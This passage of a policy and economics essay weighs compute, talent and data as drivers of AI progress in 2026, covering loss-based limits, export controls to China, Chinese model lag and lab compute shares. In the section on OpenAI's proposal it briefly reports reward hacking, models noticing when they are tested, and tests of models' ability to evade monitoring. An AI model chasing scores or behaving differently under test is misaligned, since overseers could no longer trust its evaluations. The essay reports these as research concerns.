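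Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports building smarter AI but calls for limits, which could rise over time, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first test should concern how well people can monitor the models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI proposes to set the limits partly by pretraining loss.

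### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure a week earlier. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they had reached a specific milestone in safety research, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki argues that capabilities nobody trained for tend to appear as the loss falls. For example, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

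As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same loss, so a limit on loss continues to cover equally good base models that a fixed compute threshold can miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that a METR employee, posting in a personal capacity, preferred loss to compute alone for this reason. A limit on loss regulates the effective compute of pretraining rather than chips.

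Pachocki did not name the first limit, but expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before using them. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. If the loss keeps falling at the rate that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in about five months.

Effective compute gives a wider range of dates because the lowest possible loss is unknown. On the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for GPT-4, reducing the loss from 0.761 to 0.70 requires 2.5 times as much effective compute if the minimum is 0.3, and about 22 times as much if it is 0.6. With effective compute growing 24-fold a year, that would take between three and a half months and almost a year. A regulator could still enforce the limit without knowing the minimum, but would have little idea how much time the limit left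 for safety research.

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure but argued that a limit on loss is not enough, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he pointed out that such a limit would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure. A company whose loss was measured on code might leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model to program afterwards. Even an honest company would have reason to shift work from pretraining to reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the small model Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Limiting pretraining might therefore hold back the better-behaved models, although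 Kaplan cautions that larger models are also better at noticing when someone is testing them.

Pachocki had already acknowledged several of these problems, including the neglect of reinforcement learning and the difficulty of comparing companies that use different test text. Hindustan Times also questions whether developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would accept a shared limit.

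Kaplan would instead combine several measures: benchmarks of finished models, tests of their ability to evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how a company divides its compute to this list. This combination is harder to write into law than a single number, but it would have covered o3. Compute remains one of several measures, which is appropriate if post-training and research methods can raise capabilities without larger training runs.

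### Elections, incidents and lobbying

American politics changed much faster than the supply of chips in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. According to Saxena, it would have covered a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and brought the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. By December, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the two competing proposals all left stronger state laws in place.

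The Hugging Face incident and an election came between the two drafts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats, so the poll doesn't prove that AI decided the result. Still, a forecaster with only a chart of compute could not have predicted the new majority or the change in the bills.

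But compute did contribute to the public mood. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how anger about data centres merged with fears about uncontrolled AI agents after the incident. More data centres mean more neighbours who object, and more capable agents can cause more serious accidents. So regulation is partly a response to compute, though an irregular one.

Compute owners try to influence regulation. Fortune (2026) reports that a critic pointed to lobbying by OpenAI executives through Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports industry-friendly policies. President Trump also sided with opponents of state regulation. His executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding grants (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Governors of both parties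 objected, and an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

The large AI companies have not lobbied for a single position. thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad federal preemption and regards the proposed law as a minimum. When the companies' leaders called for a slowdown in September, Trump replied that strong regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. Congress is considering bills that would let officials block the companies' products, which it probably would not do if owning compute gave companies control over the law. The companies may still weaken those bills before any passes.

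### What an inspector can check

A government can pass a rule for reasons unrelated to compute and still rely on compute to enforce it, because inspectors can find and count chips more easily than ideas or copied datasets.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a proposed agreement between the United States and China to pause frontier AI development, based on a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each country would declare its chips for inspectors to count, and training could take place only in data centres that the inspectors audited. The agreement would hold only if each country could detect a secret project and respond before it succeeded.

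Gan models a country that is six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower initially needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns much less from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. After 24 months, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up, so the leader would have to notice cheating much sooner. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to support the agreement after 18.9 months, although the proposed pause is supposed to last five years. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start.

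Gan acknowledges that these dates depend on assumed payoffs and an invented follower, but the mechanism is more general. A rule that restricts what people do with chips gets harder to enforce as the number of chips grows, even if everyone has obeyed it so far. In Gan's model, freezing the stock of compute would stop the catch-up time from shrinking.

Rules about research methods are harder to check than rules about chips. Techtrenches.dev points out that outsiders saw neither the original date for Anthropic's next pretraining run nor the start of the run. They also can't see whether a team has used a new model for safety research, which the 14-day rule allows, or for capabilities research, which it forbids. Embedded assessors could look at the relevant internal records, but their value depends on what they may publish. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to state whether its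 findings depended on redacted evidence, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

Other rules can be enforced without inspecting chips. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale in Europe, and authors' lawyers found evidence of pirated books in Anthropic's internal records. Compute is therefore most useful for enforcement when the forbidden activity takes place inside a company or a rival country and results in no product.

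### Slower development or a change of place

Local opposition to data centres has probably done more than any AI law to restrict an input to AI development in the United States. But the cancelled projects were worth only about $28 billion a year, while the large cloud companies were investing about 25 times as much in 2026, and some of the projects may have gone ahead in another county. The $28 billion does not count delays, which could matter more. Nobody has measured how much research the cancellations or delays prevented.

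The compute thresholds have had no visible effect on the pace of AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, a year in which SB 53 took effect and the AI Act's duties already applied. Progress might have been faster without these laws, but neither was meant to limit it, and they mainly changed what developers document and report.

European rules have more clearly changed where people can use a model. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. OpenAI did not have to stop training models in the meantime.

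The most direct delays have come from companies' own decisions. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic has postponed its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller experiments continue, so the run may start with better algorithms, which would make up for part of the delay.

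Techtrenches.dev doubts that the delay is much of a sacrifice, since Anthropic released new models shortly before its stock-market listing and decides for itself when to resume. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic therefore probably did postpone the run, though the disclosure doesn't show how much the delay slowed its research.

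Holding back a finished model affects development less directly. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, and Amodei believes this used up a significant part of a lead of several months. The company could still use Mythos for its own research. But a model without customers brings in no revenue for chips and no data from users, so a long enough delay would eventually slow development too.

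## Companies and countries rich in one input and poor in another

Compute, data and talent usually grow together because the same money pays for all three, so companies and countries with a lot of one input and little of another are the best available tests of the three positions. If compute comes first, the developers with the most chips should lead, and a country without good chips should fall behind however many researchers it has. If the inputs are separate, developers with plenty of chips should still build poor models when they are short of talent or data. If the inputs form a feedback system, developers should find substitutes for whatever they lack and use early success to pay for more of it.

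### American controls on chips for China

China has many AI researchers and a lot of data, but since 2022 it has had limited access to the best chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses export controls to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. The controls have changed several times.

| Date | What the US government did |
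|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | Extended the controls to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment |
| December 2025 | Allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to selected Chinese customers with a 25% duty, but not of its newer Blackwell chips |
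| November 2026 | Extended the controls to foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies |

The US tightened its export controls on advanced computing in 2024 (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials relaxed the controls in 2025, partly to slow China's efforts to make its own chips. The Chinese government has also restricted supply. In August 2025 it warned companies against buying Nvidia's H20, and it later considered letting them import H200s only if they also bought Chinese chips. Some of China's chip shortage may therefore be its government's choice.

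The latest rule closes a large gap, which was that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold is roughly 750 Nvidia H100s, fewer than the 1,024 used for Olmo 3. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

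### What Chinese developers say they lack

The most detailed account of these limits comes from a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the company suspended a funding round partly because reports of the meeting had frustrated Liang. This suggests that at least some of the transcript is genuine.

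Swissinfo's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha* reports that Liang, the founder of DeepSeek, blamed its gap with American companies on compute, which he thought also explained their advantages in talent and models. He said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind and got comparable results with about a twentieth of the compute. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2024 but only about an 87th of what it used a year later. Liang may therefore have been comparing DeepSeek with American companies at the time they had similar models.

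According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang said that expert-labelled data takes time to build up and that neither money nor chips would speed this up much, which would make data a separate limit. But Liang also said that DeepSeek could not afford as much labelling as American companies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that money would help little. Liang said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, which suggests that the company was making up for a shortage of data with talent. Liang expected the talent shortage to ease within two or three years as more people trained.

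Liang had a reason to emphasise compute, because he was asking for money that would partly pay for chips, but DeepSeek's later actions support the claim. Caixin's *算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports that in November DeepSeek stopped supporting long conversations that had been inactive for 72 hours, limited how much of a long document its chatbot would read, and told users that it lacked computing power. This is direct evidence of a shortage of inference compute, but it does not show how much the shortage slowed research.

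Chinese chips cannot yet fully replace Nvidia's. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which officials had encouraged it to use. In the transcript, Liang estimated that four of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips could replace one Nvidia chip. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* notes that Liang did not say which kind of work he meant, so the ratio may not apply to training.

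### How far Chinese models trail

Evaluators usually estimate the lag by finding an older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one, then counting the months between their releases. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed similarly overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes a longer lag in CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives results for hacking and other cyber tasks.

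Epoch AI measures open-weight models, the best of which have mostly been Chinese. It covers general ability in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) and gives a later estimate for cyber tasks in *Leading AI companies*.

| What the evaluators tested | Evaluator | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, several fields | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, several fields | CAISI | 6 months |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026, general ability | Epoch AI | 4 months |
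| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test accounts for some of the spread. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. Developers can train for a public test, and a better model has little room to score higher on an easy one. The Decoder notes that CAISI, an American agency, may have a political interest in the result, but a private test is still harder to prepare for.

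The lag also changes within months. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and ranked third on a broader index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By September it had fallen to ninth on that index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Even in July it was much weaker at cyber tasks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

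By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the lag could reach nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the scores can't be compared directly with those from July.

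Four years after the first controls, Chinese developers trail American ones by only a short time. This counts against the simplest compute-first view, under which developers with so few chips should be much further behind. But the controls did not completely cut off Chinese developers' access to American compute, and these developers also learned from American models.

### Rented chips, smuggled chips and copied answers

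Chinese companies have rented so much computing power abroad that counts of chips inside China understate the compute available to them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. Other companies got restricted chips more directly. Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese news, includes a report that large Chinese companies increasingly buy restricted Nvidia B300s without intermediaries.

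American investigators also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Nobody has published a reliable count of the smuggled chips.

Distillation, or training on a rival's answers, makes the test even harder to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with Claude and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Three American security agencies made a similar accusation that month. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design. Chinese developers also buy training data from American vendors, so not all of their data is their own.

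Leading Chinese AI companies also have less money than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI, the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised about $7 billion, less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Many Chinese developers would therefore probably have had fewer chips than their American rivals even without export controls.

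In late 2026, safeguards against distillation improved and a new US chip rule arrived at almost the same time, so their effects on Chinese developers are hard to separate. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from anonymous sources, that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The safeguards had already delayed the model, and the chip rule could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the safeguards had slowed its development too, and that the chip rule could slow it further. According to this person, if Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, it expects major releases every 12 months or more instead of every six, and Chinese data centres couldn't make up for the loss.

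The shortages have already led to substitution, as the feedback view predicts. According to the same anonymous sources, Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe and has begun to distil models from Google and Meta. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion.

Chinese models are also cheap to use. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, AISI calculated a cost per task of $12.50 for Claude and $0.28 for DeepSeek. Profit margins may explain part of the gap, but the gap fits Liang's claim that Chinese developers work harder on efficiency because they have to.

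### Who uses the world's AI compute

Comparing companies within the United States removes export controls as a factor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The table gives the estimates in thousands of H100 equivalents, and each developer's share of the roughly 16 million probably operating worldwide at the time.

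| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 4% |

The world total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which assumes that newly sold chips take three months to come into use. If they take six months, the total falls to about 12 million and OpenAI's share rises to 15 percent, the top of Epoch AI's range of 10 to 15 percent. The five together used less than half of the world's AI compute.

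Companies rank differently by how much compute they own. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, and some of the rest ran internal services such as recommendations. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Anthropic seems to be a counterexample to the compute-first view. At the end of 2025 it used about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI, yet in November 2026 its model Claude Fable 5.2 was at or near the top of the main rankings. Better research methods or a stronger focus on programming could explain this.

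But the difference in compute available for research was probably smaller. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its compute budget on research. If these shares also applied to the chips in use in December, Anthropic had about 82 percent as much research compute as OpenAI. Anthropic then increased its compute spending faster than OpenAI, so the gap may have almost closed before Fable 5.2 appeared. Anthropic's success therefore shows that a company can reach the frontier with somewhat less compute than a competitor, but not that it can do so with little compute.

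Investors and customers attracted by Anthropic's models supplied the money for that growth, as the feedback view would predict. In an example from Epoch AI, if the two leading companies' compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share of the world's compute would double from 20 to 40 percent in about two and a half years. Compute would then be partly a result of leadership as well as a cause of it.

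Google had no obvious shortage of any input. It had about as much compute for frontier AI as OpenAI, excellent researchers and more user data than almost anyone. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI considered Google DeepMind behind OpenAI and Anthropic in programming with AI agents. Different priorities and management could explain this, but none of the three models includes these factors.

Meta had plenty of compute, but its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025. It then offered prominent researchers very high pay to join a new group, and by September 2026 its latest model ranked above Kimi K3. This sequence supports treating talent as a separate input. But Meta also rented more chips from late 2025 and probably moved some of its own from advertising and content recommendations to frontier AI, so the improvement could have come from the researchers, the compute or both.

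SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had the least compute of the five but a lot for a company founded in 2023. It built very large data centres quickly, and its Grok 4 model led the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025. This supports the view that compute is the main bottleneck, although experienced researchers from other laboratories had also joined the company.

In 2026 SpaceXAI rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 provided the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, roughly half of what SpaceXAI had used in December. If compute is the main bottleneck, it is hard to explain why a developer would rent so many chips to a competitor. SpaceXAI may have had too few customers to use them well. Or it may just have accepted a good price, since it was planning to expand Colossus 2 and chip rental prices had risen by about 30 percent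 that year. Its new models still outranked Kimi K3 in September.

### Start-ups with well-known founders

Start-ups founded by prominent researchers have talent but far less compute. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, which raised $2 billion in 2025. In November 2026 it released Inkling 2 Mini, a small open-weight model. According to Tom's Hardware, the model scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B. A small team can apparently catch up with a much larger company's small models. Fable 5.2 scored more than three times as high, but Inkling 2 Mini, as a small model, is meant to run on ordinary hardware, so its score does not show how good a model Thinking Machines could build.

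Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. It put research before products, so the lack of a model in its first year doesn't show that it lacked compute. In 2025, two start-up co-founders left for Meta, Daniel Gross from Safe Superintelligence and Andrew Tulloch from Thinking Machines. Their moves fit the idea that researchers go where the chips are, although Meta was also offering a lot of money.

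Anthropic began in 2021 as a small company founded by people who had left OpenAI. Its researchers' reputation helped it raise money for compute before it had a product to sell. Its growth shows why start-ups are a biased test of how useful talent is without compute. The successful ones raise money and buy compute, so they no longer count as compute-poor, and those that remain in that group make talent look less useful than it is.

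### Europe and the Gulf states

Europe has strong researchers but less capital for AI than the United States. DeepMind began in London in 2010 and gained access to Google's compute after Google bought it in 2014. Much of the work European researchers did there is now credited to an American company. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023 by former DeepMind and Meta researchers, remained independent. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, while OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year.

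Regulation is another common explanation for Europe's position, but comparing Europe with the United States can't isolate the effect of law. American companies had led for years when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Older privacy laws, or companies' expectations of the Act, may have discouraged some investment earlier, but high energy prices and a fragmented market could also have mattered.

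The United Arab Emirates has plenty of capital and energy, but relatively few experienced AI researchers. In September 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, which took about four times as much compute to train as Meta's Llama 2 70B. On Hugging Face's ranking of open models, Falcon scored 68.7 and Llama 2 scored 67.4. The extra compute seems to have improved the score very little, possibly because Meta had better data or more experience.

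That same month, Mistral released a model with 7 billion parameters that outperformed the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on Mistral's benchmarks. The two cases suggest that skill in choosing data and training methods mattered a lot at that scale. They are weaker evidence about 2026, when frontier training and the experiments behind it require far more compute than either organisation used in 2023.

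The Gulf's access to chips also depends on American law. The Legal 500 reports that most transfers of advanced chips to the UAE still need an American licence, although BIS presumes approval and exempts some listed buyers. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil faced new licence requirements in November 2026. A country can therefore have enough money and electricity for large data centres but little control over whether it gets the chips. Even a country with data centres may be hosting someone else's research, as Europe would be if Moonshot rented chips there.

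### Why the cases do not give an elasticity

The table sets the cases against the three positions.

| Case | Compute comes first | Inputs are separate | Inputs form a feedback system |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Supported by developers' complaints, but the lag is short | Supported by the time needed to build up expert data | Supported by the search for efficient designs and other sources |
| Anthropic | Weakly contradicted, since it caught up with less compute | Supported if better methods made the difference | Supported, since its models attracted money for chips |
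| Google | Contradicted in programming | Not explained by a shortage of data or talent | Unclear |
| Meta | Contradicted by Llama 4 | Supported by the improvement after hiring | Unclear, since compute also grew |
| SpaceXAI | Supported by its fast start | Supported if it lacked customers rather than chips | Partly supported, since chips moved to a company with more demand |
| Start-ups | Supported by the gap to the frontier | Supported by good small models | Supported by Anthropic's early growth |
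| Europe | Supported if capital for chips was the main shortage | Supported if law or energy mattered separately | Supported, since DeepMind joined a richer company |
| UAE | Contradicted by Falcon | Supported by Falcon | Unclear |

Simple compute-first predictions fail in several of these cases, but most fit more than one position. It is also impossible to calculate from them how much an extra chip or researcher contributes. In a simple model, the difference in capability between developers 1 and 2 would be

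ln(Y₁/Y₂) = a ln(K₁/K₂) + b ln(L₁/L₂) + d ln(D₁/D₂) + u.

Y is effective training compute, K is chips, L is talent and D is data. The unknowns a, b and d are the effects of each input, and u covers everything else, including management, law and luck. Each comparison provides one equation but adds another unknown u. Few cases have usable measurements of talent or data.

In China, DeepSeek had about 1/87 as many chips as OpenAI, and Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by 8 points on its index. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so the gap corresponds to a 3.4-fold difference in effective compute. The next table shows the result if chips explain the whole gap, and how much it changes under two invented corrections. One assumes that DeepSeek had access to four times as many chips as it reported, and the other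 that distillation hid half of the true gap.

| Assumption | Difference in chips | Gap in points | Implied effect of chips (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported figures | 87-fold | 8 | 0.28 |
| Four times as many chips | 22-fold | 8 | 0.40 |
| Distillation hid half the gap | 87-fold | 16 | 0.55 |
| Both | 22-fold | 16 | 0.80 |

Ten times as many chips would raise effective compute about 1.9-fold with an exponent of 0.28, and more than sixfold with an exponent of 0.80. The calculation also pairs one company's chips with a gap measured across many models, including some from developers with different resources.

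The choice of cases adds another bias. DeepSeek became famous because its results were surprising for a company with so few chips, while the many companies that had few chips and produced nothing notable are little known. Famous cases therefore make compute look less important than it would in a random sample of developers.

Even an accurate value of *a* would not be the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips. Estimating that would require observing how similar developers change their mix of chips and researchers after the price or supply of chips changes for an unrelated reason. The November 2026 rule will change the supply of chips for some Chinese developers, but they are losing access to American models' answers at the same time.
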